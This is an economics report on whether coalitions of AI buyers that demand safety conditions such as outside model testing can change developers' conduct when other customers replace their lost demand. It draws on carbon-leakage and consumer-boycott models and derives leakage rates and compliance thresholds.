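# Demand leakage from AI purchasing coalitions: when other customers replace the buyers who demand safety

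## What a purchasing coalition asks for and how its demand can leak

A safety-conditioned coalition is a group of buyers who agree to purchase artificial intelligence (AI) only from developers that meet stated safety conditions. The members' leverage is the money they withhold from a developer that refuses. Demand leakage weakens that leverage because the developer may then sell more to outside buyers, meaning all customers who do not impose the coalition's conditions.

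Suppose a group of banks and hospitals agrees to buy only from labs that let outside experts test their most capable models before release. One lab refuses, and the members cancel their contracts. The computing capacity that served them is now idle, so the lab offers it at a discount to a defence agency, a foreign telephone company and a few thousand smaller firms whose managers never ask about testing. Some months later, the lab's revenue has almost recovered, and its engineers still test models as before.

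The group is hypothetical, but its condition resembles things that already exist. In August 2026 the US government finalised plans for voluntary cybersecurity assessments of advanced AI models, and PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggested that banks and other regulated companies might soon treat these assessments as an inspection stamp.

### Carbon leakage and its counterpart in AI

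Economists know this problem from climate policy. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, define carbon leakage as a change in emissions outside a country or region that climate policy inside it brings about. The usual worry is an increase, so that some of the emissions a carbon price removes at home reappear abroad. Leakage can also be negative, as when clean technology that firms develop under the policy spreads to places without one. (The AI equivalent would be a testing method that one lab builds to satisfy a coalition and that its rivals then copy.)

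Chen and colleagues distinguish five channels of carbon leakage, and two of them matter most here. In the competitiveness channel, a carbon price raises costs for producers such as cement plants. Plants in countries without the price take their customers, and new investment eventually follows, so production moves abroad. The energy channel requires no relocation. Climate policy lowers one region's demand for coal and oil, which lowers their world price, so buyers elsewhere burn more. Bushnell, Peterman and Wolfram (2008), in *Local Solutions to Global Problems*, call this second effect demand-side leakage and use "leakage" alone for physical relocation. Estimates of the size of carbon leakage vary widely.

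AI purchasing resembles the energy channel because a coalition acts on demand. Its withdrawal leaves the lab with unsold capacity, but doesn't tax the lab's production or give the lab a reason to move to another country. The lab has already paid for its chips and data centres, or signed long contracts for them, so it gains by selling the spare capacity at any price above the running cost. It can cut prices, raise usage limits or shorten a waiting list, and outside buyers then use more. Demand leakage is the rise in outside buyers' purchases caused by the coalition's withdrawal. The volume leakage rate, *L*, is that rise divided by the fall in the coalition's own purchases. If the banks and hospitals give up 100 units of computing and outside buyers take up 60 units more than they otherwise would, *L* is 60%.

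The same leakage rate can matter more for a purchasing coalition than for a climate coalition. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a climate coalition with 60% leakage still cuts emissions by 40 tonnes for every 100 its members give up. The banks and hospitals object to how the lab tests its models, and selling fewer answers from an untested model does not get it tested. If the lab would rather accept the remaining loss than let testers in, a purchasing coalition with 60% leakage may achieve nothing.

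That is a little too strong, since lower sales leave less money for the next model and some harms, such as misuse by customers, grow with use. But it explains why the lab's decision depends more on revenue than on volume. The revenue replacement rate, *r*, is the share of the revenue lost from the coalition that the lab recovers from outside buyers because the coalition left. If the lab has to discount heavily to find those buyers, *r* can be well below *L*.

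### Buying less and buying elsewhere

Members of a purchasing coalition can withdraw, which means buying less AI altogether, or switch to a developer that complies. Demand leaks differently in each case.

Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, proposed a public boycott that would last until the leading labs put their affairs in order. This was one critic's appeal to the public, not an agreement among organisations. A hospital whose doctors already dictate their notes to an AI system would probably find it much easier to switch to another system than to do without one.

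To illustrate the difference, suppose Lab A permits outside testing and Lab B refuses it. Each can supply 100 units and sells all of them. The coalition initially buys 30 units from Lab B. In any scenario where Lab B has to look for new buyers, it finds outside buyers for 20 of those 30 units.

| What the coalition does | Lab A sells | Lab B sells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps buying from Lab B | 100 | 100 | 200 |
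| Withdraws | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Switches, and Lab A has no room to grow | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Switches, and Lab A adds 30 units | 130 | 90 | 220 |

If the coalition withdraws, Lab B loses 10 units of sales and *L* is two thirds. As in the energy channel, cheaper capacity draws in new use.

If Lab A is already at capacity when the coalition switches to it, the coalition outbids 30 units' worth of Lab A's existing customers, who do not care about testing. Those customers then take up the capacity the coalition left at Lab B, and both labs sell as much as before. Economists call this swap reshuffling. Outside buyers purchase no more in total, so a measure of total demand would show no leakage, even though Lab B has replaced every unit it lost. Bushnell and colleagues explain that when buyers and sellers can rematch completely, prices do not change and so do not trigger demand-side leakage,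 which begins only when rematching is incomplete.

Complete rematching happens only if the coalition's members find Lab A's models as good as Lab B's, the displaced customers are indifferent between the two, and switching labs takes almost no money or effort. Business customers who have built software around one lab's models do not fit these conditions well.

If Lab A can expand, it grows relative to Lab B, which is what most coalitions would want. But total AI use is then higher than in any other case, because Lab A has grown and Lab B has refilled most of its capacity at a discount. Members who worry about untested models could call this a success, but those who worry about the overall pace of AI development would have made things worse by their own measure.

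### What a condition can reach

A developer's sales mix is the set of customers it sells to and the product versions each of them gets. Its lab conduct is how it trains, tests, secures and releases its models for everyone. A coalition concerned with frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, wants to change lab conduct, but its purchases directly affect only the sales mix.

How far a condition reaches depends on whether the developer can meet it for some customers and not others. A condition is separable if the developer can meet it for coalition customers alone. The standard example is a promise not to train on a customer's data. According to *AI generated output ownership contract clauses*, a guide by the consultancy Redress Compliance, the business tiers of AI products usually exclude customer data from training, but only for the product the customer buys and only if the signed agreement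 contains the clause. In the first drafts the consultancy reviewed, 50 to 70% of default or standard tiers allowed the vendor to reuse inputs for training. One lab can therefore train on some customers' data while excluding others'. A developer can also promise to store one hospital's records in the hospital's own country without doing the same for other customers.

A firm-wide condition is one the developer can meet only by changing what it does as a whole. The clearest example is a limit on training. If a lab agrees not to train a model beyond a certain level of capability until particular safeguards are in place, it cannot apply that limit only for hospitals, because the training run either happens or does not. Another example is security for model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model, because a thief who copies the weights gets the same model whoever the lab's customers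 are.

The outside testing requirement in the opening example is firm-wide only if it covers every frontier model the lab builds. If it covers only the models that members buy, the lab can submit last year's model for testing, sell it to the banks, and release its newest model untested to everyone else.

Leakage matters mainly for firm-wide conditions, which force a lab to choose between its practices and the members' money. The more of that money outside buyers will replace, the less revenue the lab loses by refusing. A lab will usually meet a separable condition for the members alone and keep their business. The members then withdraw no demand, so none leaks, but the lab carries on as before with other customers.

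A condition that a vendor could limit to the buyers who demand it can still reach other customers if keeping separate products costs more. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, gives the example of Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act, under which federal agencies must buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors could have kept separate product lines for the government and everyone else, but they found it cheaper to build accessibility into a single product, so customers who had never asked for it received it too. Something similar could happen with an expensive change to a model. It is less likely with data-handling terms, which a lab can apply to individual accounts at little cost.

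### Who could take the coalition's place

Four groups of outside buyers could replace the banks and hospitals: defence agencies, foreign customers, consumers, and enterprises that demand less.

Defence agencies may set conditions that conflict with a coalition's. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* recounts that the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for some kinds of surveillance and weapons work. Tillipman writes that a court later temporarily blocked the designation. The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, not how the lab tests it, but it shows a large buyer penalising a developer for restraint.

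Foreign customers are governments and companies outside the countries where the coalition's members operate. A coalition of American banks has no obvious way to influence what a ministry or telephone company abroad buys, unless that buyer chooses to join.

A lab that lost its banks as customers would find many consumers left to sign up, but could not count on keeping them. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a study of US card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only 2.9% of consumers in the study paid for any of these services in April 2026, and those who did often switched or cancelled. Consumers can also leave together, though so far for reasons other than safety. QuitGPT, a campaign against ChatGPT, said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, and Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026)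 connects the campaign with political donations by OpenAI's president.

Less demanding enterprises are probably the closest substitutes, since they buy much the same products under much the same contracts. At a workshop that the British trade association techUK held in March 2026, vendors, lawyers and procurement staff said that such buyers rarely ask for model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. They also said that most procurement staff could not interpret one. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) adds that buyers lack either the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand fuller disclosure.

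### The coalitions that exist

As of early December 2026, no coalition of buyers appears to make its purchases depend on how a developer trains, tests or secures frontier models. The closest is the GovAI Coalition, an alliance of American public agencies. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page, it began when vendors hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, and staff in other agencies reported the same problem. About 50 agencies met in November 2023. By early 2025, the coalition had more than 1,700 members from 600 agencies, according to its partner Pavilion, a procurement platform.

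Pooling has helped agencies get information from vendors. Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, report that agencies struggled on their own to make vendors fill in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a form covering matters such as a system's training data and updates, and did better together. The coalition's standard contract also binds vendors on performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. But according to the coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), these terms apply to the system an agency buys, and the guide includes no condition on training frontier models. A vendor could meet most of the terms product by product. Sharma and Adler also doubt that vendors will accept stricter or costlier standards as readily, because a few companies dominate the market.

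California has begun a similar effort as a single buyer. A March 2026 order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend vendor certifications that may later be added to state contracts, as Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains. The planned vetting covers illegal content, biased models and violations of civil rights and free speech, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026).

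Buyers who want to require outside testing also need testers they can rely on. Tech Policy Press' *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* points out that AI lacks the independent laboratories and certification that public buyers depend on for other goods. That may be changing, because California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to a new state law for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks.

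Recent moves on frontier safety have come from governments and the labs themselves. By May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had voluntary testing agreements with a US Commerce Department office, which Tillipman says had completed more than 40 assessments. In September, six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

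A coalition that asked these labs only for "outside testing" would therefore be asking for something they already allow in some form. To change what they do, it would have to ask for more, perhaps that they publish the results or delay a release when a test goes badly. No group of buyers has yet made such a demand and tracked which customers replaced the lost sales, so the evidence on demand leakage in AI is mostly indirect. It comes from climate policy, buyer coalitions in other markets, and disputes between AI labs and single large customers.

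## Economic theory: how much of the withdrawn demand outside buyers take up

When a coalition buys less AI, the price falls and outside buyers buy more. How much more depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. If a 1% price cut leads outside buyers to buy 2% more computing, their demand elasticity is 2 in size. If the same cut leads labs to supply 1% less, the supply elasticity is 1. A lab that has already paid for its chips has a supply elasticity near zero in the short run.

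### The leakage rate for a small withdrawal

The simplest case is a competitive market, in which many labs sell the same product at a single price that none of them controls. Suppose customers buy 100 units of computing, the coalition buys 20 of these, and the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1. The coalition then gives up one unit and does not buy it elsewhere. At the old price, labs have one unit left over, so the price falls. For each 1% fall, outside buyers add 0.8 units to the 80 they already buy, and labs supply 1 unit less. Outside buyers therefore take up 0.8/1.8, or 44%, of the unit the coalition gave up, and the other 56% is a real reduction in use.

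The same steps work for any numbers. Call the coalition's share of purchases *s*, the size of outside buyers' elasticity η (eta) and the supply elasticity ε (epsilon). For each 1% fall in price, outside purchases rise by η(1 − *s*) percent of the market and supply falls by ε percent. The volume leakage rate is the outside buyers' part of the total:

*L* = η(1 − *s*) / (ε + η(1 − *s*))

Leakage depends heavily on the elasticity of supply. With a 20% coalition and η = 1, *L* is 100% if capacity is fixed (ε = 0), because the price falls until outside buyers take up all the withdrawn demand. It is 44% if ε = 1, as in the example, and 17% if ε = 4. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, find the same pattern in fuel markets, where leakage falls as supply becomes more elastic and rises as demand becomes more elastic.

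Supply usually becomes more elastic with time. Over a few weeks a lab can only run the chips it has, but over a few years it can respond to lower prices by ordering fewer. Even if other buyers take up all the withdrawn demand this month, the withdrawal may therefore reduce total use later, provided no other company takes the chips the lab no longer orders.

A larger coalition leaves fewer outside buyers to respond, which lowers leakage. With both elasticities at 1, *L* is 33% for a coalition with half the market. But the formula applies to a small withdrawal, and leakage rises as a coalition withdraws more of its demand. If the 20% coalition withdraws completely, one unit at a time, outside buyers make up a growing share of the remaining customers, and the leakage on each unit rises from 44% to 50%. Suppliers may also become less responsive to price as the coalition withdraws. *Fossil Fuel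 Supply, Leakage and the Effectiveness of Border Measures* shows that most economy-wide climate models include a supply elasticity that shrinks in this way, so leakage rises sharply on the last tonnes a large coalition cuts.

### Why being small does not help

A single hospital's withdrawal can leak even though the hospital buys too little AI to move the price noticeably. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) models one buyer among many others and lets the number of others grow without limit. If there are a million other buyers, one buyer's cutback lowers the price by something like a millionth, but all million respond to the lower price, and their tiny responses add up to a sizeable part of the cutback. In the limit, other buyers offset η / (ε + η) of the cutback, which is the formula above with *s* set to zero. When both elasticities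 are 1, they offset half of it.

Bushnell and colleagues, writing about climate policy in cities and states, expected such price effects to be small or even negligible for small jurisdictions. Both conclusions can be true, because the extra consumption elsewhere is a noticeable share of what the city or the hospital gave up, even though it is tiny compared with the world market.

Kaufmann and colleagues, who call the offset "dampening", surveyed 2,000 US consumers to find out whether people expect it. One version of the survey asked people to imagine cutting their own fuel use by 200 gallons a year. Across eight such cases, 38% of respondents thought total consumption would fall by less than their own cut, and most of these expected no effect. Another 54% expected it to fall by exactly the amount they cut. In a separate question about harms such as carbon emissions and low wages, half the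 respondents would pay nothing to reduce their own contribution if the total stayed the same.

Organisations may not think like consumers, but these answers suggest that some potential members of a coalition would lose interest once they understood leakage, which would make the coalition smaller. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) studies the extreme case, a good whose total emissions the law caps, so that an extra purchase raises the price of emission permits but not emissions. If the cap is tight enough, even buyers with strong morals can behave as if they were selfish, because their restraint would not reduce emissions. AI capacity works like such a cap for as long as nobody can add to it.

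### When outside buyers take everything and the lab still loses money

Even with full leakage, a lab may not recover its revenue. Suppose that capacity is fixed and a coalition that buys 20% of output leaves altogether. The price then falls until outside buyers increase their purchases from 80 units to 100. The size of the fall depends on their elasticity of demand, which the table holds constant as the price changes.

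| Outside buyers | Change in price | Change in total revenue | Revenue replacement rate (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond weakly (η = 0.5) | −36% | −36% | −0.8 |
| Respond in proportion (η = 1) | −20% | −20% | 0 |
| Respond strongly (η = 2) | −11% | −11% | 0.47 |
| Were already queuing at the old price | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*L* is 100% in every row. Revenue differs between rows because a general price cut also goes to customers who would have stayed anyway. If η = 1, outside buyers spend the same sum as before and get more for it, so the lab loses everything the coalition used to pay. If η = 0.5, they spend less, and the lab loses 1.8 times what the coalition used to pay. The lab recovers some of the coalition's spending only if η is greater than 1. For a small withdrawal, *r* = *L*(1 − 1/η).

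Early estimates put the elasticity of AI demand near the middle of the table. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities just above 1. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning an elasticity below 1. If these estimates also hold for outside buyers, a lab that refilled its capacity by cutting prices for everyone would recover very little of the lost revenue.

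A lab could do better by discounting only for new customers. If the lab in the table sold them its 20 spare units at 80% of the list price and charged everyone else as before, *r* would be 0.8. Such discounts often fail because the people who get them resell to those who do not. But *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that AI customers cannot store or resell tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write and that labs charge for. The lab would still have to stop its existing customers from signing up again as new ones.

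A coalition is weakest when enough customers are already waiting to buy at the old price, because the lab can serve them in the coalition's place and lose nothing. Labs that ration access with usage limits or waiting lists may be close to this position at busy times.

A coalition worried about harms that grow with use, such as fraud or data centres' electricity consumption, should look at *L*, whereas a lab deciding whether to let in outside testers looks at *r*. In the row where η = 1, every chip is as busy as before, so a coalition that wanted less AI use has achieved nothing. A coalition that wanted testing, however, has cost the lab a fifth of its revenue, and the lab still pays to run all its chips. As long as new customers pay no more than the coalition did, *r* cannot exceed *L*, so low volume leakage is good for both coalitions. High volume leakage is bad for the coalition that wanted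 less use, but whether it is bad for the one that wanted testing depends on the prices new customers pay.

### A boycott that has to change producers

The leakage formula describes how much people use. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) models how many producers change their practices, which is closer to what a safety coalition wants to know. Every firm in the model starts out dirty, causing a fixed amount of harm, and can become clean by paying a fixed cost. This resembles a firm-wide condition, such as outside testing of every frontier model, because the cost does not depend on who the customers are. Each firm produces and sells one unit, and its managers choose whichever method, clean or dirty, earns more.

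To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 firms each sell one unit at $100 to a market of 1,000 identical buyers. The quantity buyers purchase falls linearly as the price rises, reaching zero at $140. It costs a firm $20 to become clean. Now 100 of the buyers, or 10%, commit to buying only from clean firms.

A firm will become clean only if it earns as much as it would by staying dirty, so clean goods have to sell for $20 more than dirty ones. The boycotters are a tenth of the market, and their departure lowers the dirty price by only a tenth of that gap, from $100 to $98. They pay $118 for clean goods, and at that price each buys 0.55 units instead of one. Together they buy 55 units, so 55 firms become clean, or 5.5% of the total. The other 900 buyers pay $2 less than before, buy 1.05 units each, and take everything the dirty firms produce.

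This is why, as Broccardo and colleagues put it in a summary of their work, a boycott by 10% of buyers cleans up less than 10% of firms. In general, if *b* is the share of buyers who boycott, *N* the number of firms per buyer, *d* the cost of becoming clean and *t* the price cut that persuades a buyer to purchase one more unit, the number of clean firms per buyer is:

*bN* − *d b*(1 − *b*) / *t*

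The second term is the shortfall that the selfish buyers cause. It shrinks as the boycott approaches the whole market, so large boycotts are more effective for their size. In the example, a boycott by half the buyers cleans up 37.5% of firms, almost seven times as many as a boycott by a tenth.

A high cost of becoming clean can eliminate the effect of a small boycott. If the change cost $50, a clean firm would at first have to charge more than $140, which nobody would pay. The boycotters would go without, other buyers would buy the dirty goods at a slightly lower price, and no firm would change until more than 20% of buyers joined the boycott.

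#### Who would join

The example took the boycotters' commitment as given, but Broccardo and colleagues also work out whether buyers would choose to join. In their model, each buyer compares her own loss with the harm she prevents, weighted by how much she cares about other people. The first person to join gives up one unit at $100 and buys half a unit at $120, which costs her $15 in lost enjoyment. Her switch turns half a firm clean, so she would have to value a whole clean firm at $30 or more to join, even though becoming clean costs the firm only $20.

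Joining gets easier as others join, because the clean price falls. The last buyer to join a boycott of the whole market needs to value a clean firm at only about $17. If every buyer valued a clean firm at $25, joining would be worthwhile only once more than a sixth of buyers had joined, so the model can settle with either nobody or everyone boycotting. A purchasing coalition could get past the first sixth with a pledge that binds its members only once enough of them have signed.

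Broccardo and colleagues prove that nobody joins a boycott if even the most public-spirited buyer values making a firm clean at less than three quarters of what it costs. They also show that people will sometimes join a boycott that forces firms to spend more on cleaning up than avoiding the harm is worth, so willingness to boycott is a poor guide to whether a boycott is a good idea. For AI, this is a reason to ask whether a safety condition is worth its cost before asking whether a coalition could enforce it.

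Members may also abandon the boycott. Once enough firms have become clean, each boycotter is tempted to return to the cheaper dirty goods, and firms that foresee this will not change. Broccardo and colleagues think large organisations can make more credible promises than individuals because outsiders can check whether they keep them. Their example is Unilever, which promised in June 2020 to keep its advertisements off Facebook and Twitter for the rest of the year. A bank's choice of AI supplier is harder to observe than an advertisement, so a coalition of banks would probably need audits or published contracts.

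#### Why they prefer shareholder votes

Broccardo and colleagues find that shareholders who vote ("voice") can usually do more than customers who leave ("exit"). They give the example of the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to pollute the Ohio River with a toxic substance rather than pay for incineration. Incineration would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm.

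The Bronfman family, which owned about 20% of DuPont, would have borne $3.8 million of the cost, while an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole US stock market would have borne 19 cents. Almost anyone who cares even slightly about other people would give up 19 cents to prevent harm on that scale. If most shareholders are like this investor and the vote is binding, the company pays for incineration, and the selfish shareholders bear part of the cost too, whereas in a boycott they would have bought the discounted goods.

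A vote is therefore much less prone to leakage, though a selfish bidder could still take over the company and reverse the decision. Voting achieves nothing if most shareholders care only about money, and a boycott may then do better. Shareholders also cannot outvote one person who controls most of the votes, as Broccardo and colleagues note of Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook.

Customers have no vote, but they can offer to pay for what they want. If a coalition covered the cost of outside testing, the lab would have no reason to refuse and no demand would leak. Broccardo and colleagues consider a similar deal and identify free riding as the obstacle, because every buyer would rather someone else paid. A coalition that already collects membership fees has partly solved that problem.

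Their model also leaves out publicity, which they regard as an important benefit of boycotts. They cite research suggesting that boycotts succeed mostly by damaging the target's reputation in the media, rather than by reducing demand for its products. If that holds for AI, a coalition could influence a lab even if other buyers replaced every customer the lab lost.

### Where AI departs from the models

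Few companies sell frontier AI, but both the leakage formula and the boycott model assume many small sellers. A single lab can win customers from its rivals as well as attract new use, so demand for its models responds more strongly to price than demand for AI as a whole. If one lab faces an elasticity of 5 and the coalition made up 20% of its sales, the lab could refill its capacity with a price cut of about 4%, provided its rivals do not match the cut, and *r* would be 0.78.

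A lab with some control over its price can also leave chips idle. In the first row of the table, cutting the price to refill the capacity loses 36% of revenue, while keeping the old price and leaving a fifth of the chips unused loses 20%. A lab with no competitors would therefore leave the chips idle, but if there were several labs, each would be tempted to undercut the others.

A lab's market power can also help the coalition. In a market of 1,000 small firms, 5.5% can become clean, whereas a single lab must either meet a firm-wide condition or not. Broccardo and colleagues give the example of an employer that dominates its labour market. If enough workers refuse to work for it while it is dirty, the employer pays to become clean, and those workers bear no cost. Similarly, a lab that gave in to a large enough coalition would sell the same tested models to everyone, and the members would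 pay no special premium. The coalition size needed to make the lab give in is the compliance threshold, *s*\*.

Differences between models matter most when the coalition switches to another lab. Kaufmann and colleagues analyse a market with a clean and a dirty product that are equally useful. This market always has an equilibrium in which both products sell at the same price and a buyer who switches to the clean one changes nothing, because another buyer switches to the dirty one. Bushnell and colleagues describe this as complete rematching. If the clean product is only slightly cleaner, this is the only equilibrium.

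Differences in usefulness between AI models do not by themselves prevent demand leakage. Kaufmann and colleagues show that the same result holds when one product is better than the other, provided every buyer agrees on how much better, because prices adjust to reflect the difference. Rematching is harder when buyers disagree about which model is better, and here the evidence is more encouraging for a coalition. Demirer and colleagues find that no model dominates across uses. A programmer who prefers Lab A's model for coding will accept some increase in its price before moving to Lab B. But the coalition's own members have such preferences too, and some will be reluctant to leave Lab B.

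Labs also change their prices in steps. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge software developers a flat price per token, with no volume discounts. If a lab keeps that price after the coalition leaves, *L* and *r* are both 100% when enough other customers were already waiting for capacity, and both zero when none were, because the chips stand idle. (Kaufmann and colleagues obtain the same zero in a model where a regulator fixes the consumer price.) But labs rarely keep prices fixed for long. The cost of GPT-4-class capability fell by about 90% in its first 16 months on the market, so a lab that lost a coalition might only need to bring forward a planned price cut to replace those buyers.

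Falling prices and growing demand also make leakage hard to measure. A lab's revenue may return to its old level a year after the coalition leaves because more people use AI. The new customers replace the coalition only if the lab could not have served both. If the lab could have added capacity for everyone, it has still lost what the coalition would have paid.

Switching costs slow the replacement of withdrawn demand. Demirer and colleagues report that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, and a firm that has built software around one lab's model will not switch for a small discount. New models seem to attract customers faster than discounts would. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three releases in early 2025 and found that customers adopted improved models quickly, with usage settling within a few weeks. Some releases mostly drew users from existing models, while others expanded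 the market. If a coalition leaves just before a lab releases a much better model, other customers may replace its demand within a month. Once those customers have built their own software around the model, they could be just as slow to leave.

The models also leave out the possibility that a lab uses its spare chips to train and test its next AI model instead of selling their use. Outside buyers would then purchase nothing extra, and both *L* and *r* would be zero. The lab would have less money, but its researchers would have more computing power than before the coalition left, for as long as the lab could afford to run the chips.

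## How large a coalition must be to change a developer's conduct

A purchasing coalition can fail to change labs' conduct for three reasons. Its members may get all the AI they need from a lab that already meets their condition. A lab that does not meet the condition may lose too little money to make it change. Or that lab may meet the condition only for the members. A coalition must be large enough to avoid all three failures, and the size needed is different for each.

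### When enough supply already complies

Bushnell and colleagues use sea bass to explain reshuffling. Suppose California buys 10% of the world's sea bass and allows shops to sell only fish from boats that use sustainable methods. If more than 10% of the world's catch already comes from such boats, sellers can send that fish to California and the rest elsewhere. Californians then eat only sustainable sea bass, but no boat changes how it fishes.

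If other buyers are indifferent and redirecting the fish costs nothing, the ban changes fishing only if Californians want to buy more fish than the sustainable boats catch. A coalition's share of demand must therefore exceed the share of supply that already complies. A condition that few producers meet can work with fewer buyers than one that many already meet.

Compliant supply was too scarce to reshuffle in the case of renewable electricity. By 2008, 27 US states required electricity companies to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. Many of the targets were 15% or more, but only California and Maine generated more than 10% of their power that way. With so many states competing for it, companies could not all comply by buying renewable power from a neighbouring state. Bushnell and colleagues concluded that these rules were changing what electricity companies bought and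 would probably continue to do so.

In AI, computing capacity takes the place of fish. Suppose four labs have 100 units of capacity each, and only Lab A lets outside experts test all its frontier models. A coalition buys 15 units from each lab, for a total of 60, or 15% of all capacity. It now wants to buy all 60 from Lab A.

If Lab A is full, this is the sea-bass case. The coalition's 15% is less than the 25% of capacity that complies, so Lab A's displaced customers take over the 45 units the coalition left at Labs B, C and D, and those labs lose no sales. If Lab A has 45 idle units, the members can move in without displacing anyone, and each of the other labs loses 15% of its sales. They can win back the volume only by attracting new use, usually with lower prices.

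Spare capacity also has a drawback for the coalition. If the members needed 140 units and Lab A could supply only 100, some of them would have to go without or persuade a second lab to comply. That lab would be the only supplier for the remaining 40 units and could probably charge extra. But if Lab A can add another 100 units within a year, it can soon meet that demand itself. The other labs then gain less by complying, so the coalition has to rely on what they lose by refusing.

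If every lab already meets the condition, no coalition is large enough to change anything. A demand for "outside testing" with no further detail comes close to this, since the leading labs already allow some. If no lab meets the condition, reshuffling is impossible, but the members have nothing to buy until a lab complies. To avoid this, they could announce a date on which they will stop buying from labs that do not comply, which would give the labs time to prepare.

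### When refusing costs more than complying

A lab that cannot count on reshuffling has to compare what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by complying. The lab has yearly revenue *R*, and the coalition provides a share *s* of it. If the lab refuses, it loses the coalition's payments, *sR*, but recovers a fraction *r* of them from outside buyers, so its net loss is *s*(1 − *r*)*R*.

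If it complies, it keeps the coalition's business but pays *C*, the yearly cost of complying. It may also lose some profit, *D*, from buyers who reject a developer bound by such conditions. The lab therefore complies if:

*s*(1 − *r*)*R* > *C* + *D*

Rearranging this gives the compliance threshold:

*s*\* = (*C* + *D*) / ((1 − *r*)*R*)

Suppose the lab's revenue is 100 and complying costs 3. The table gives the share of that revenue the coalition has to provide, first if no other buyer objects to the lab's compliance and then if buyers who object reduce the lab's profit by 2.

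| Revenue replacement rate (*r*) | Threshold if *D* = 0 | Threshold if *D* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.97 | 100% | Out of reach |

Above a replacement rate of 0.97, even a coalition that provided all the lab's revenue would be too small. The threshold rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 adds three percentage points to the left-hand column, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds thirty. A wrong guess at *r* therefore matters much more if the lab is likely to replace most of the revenue it loses.

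#### What goes into the costs

A defence agency that refuses to buy from labs with outside commitments can weaken a coalition in two ways. It may buy the capacity the coalition gives up, which raises *r*, and the threat of losing its business raises *D*. In the table, adding a *D* of 2 raises every threshold by two thirds.

*D* can also be negative, because some outside buyers may prefer a lab that complies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), a study of whether European AI rules would spread abroad, notes that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the European Union's CE safety mark as a sign of quality. If outside testing reassured enough customers, a lab would submit to it without a coalition.

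Labs may also lose fewer customers by complying if they all comply together. If every frontier lab accepts outside testing, a defence agency that dislikes it cannot switch to one that refuses. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that companies in a concentrated industry find it easier to settle on the same approach. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied an EU code on hate speech worldwide.

The cost of complying depends on the condition. Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that a new quality management system, which the draft EU law required for some AI products, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. These sums are small for a large lab. A limit on training, or a long delay to a new model, could cost far more. If *C* is 30 instead of 3, the threshold is 30% when the lab replaces none of the lost revenue and 60% when it replaces half. No coalition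 can reach the threshold once *r* exceeds 0.7.

When a cost does not grow with the lab's sales, the threshold is more useful as a sum of money. Suppose a testing programme costs $30 million a year and the lab would recover half of what the coalition pays by selling to other customers. The coalition then has to pay the lab more than $60 million a year. That is 6% of revenue for a lab that earns $1 billion and 0.06% for one that earns $100 billion. As a lab grows, the threshold falls as a percentage of its revenue, but so does the coalition's fixed budget, so the coalition's position is unchanged.

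The threshold also depends on how long the coalition's business would last. If the 3 in the table were a one-off cost and the lab expected the members to stay for three years, the threshold with no replacement would fall to 1%. If the lab expected members who left to return after a few months, it would not spend much to keep them.

#### Why a larger coalition is harder to replace

The table uses a fixed *r*, but *r* falls as the coalition grows, because a lab can replace a few customers more easily than most of them. In the previous section, the lab with a demand elasticity of 5 had an *r* of 0.78 after losing a coalition that bought 20% of its output. If the coalition had bought half its output, the lab would have had to cut its price by about 13% to refill its capacity, and *r* would have been 0.74.

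If capacity is fixed and the elasticity η stays constant as the price changes, the lab loses a fraction 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/η) of its revenue when it refills its capacity this way. With *D* = 0, the threshold is then:

*s*\* = 1 − (1 − *C*/*R*)^η

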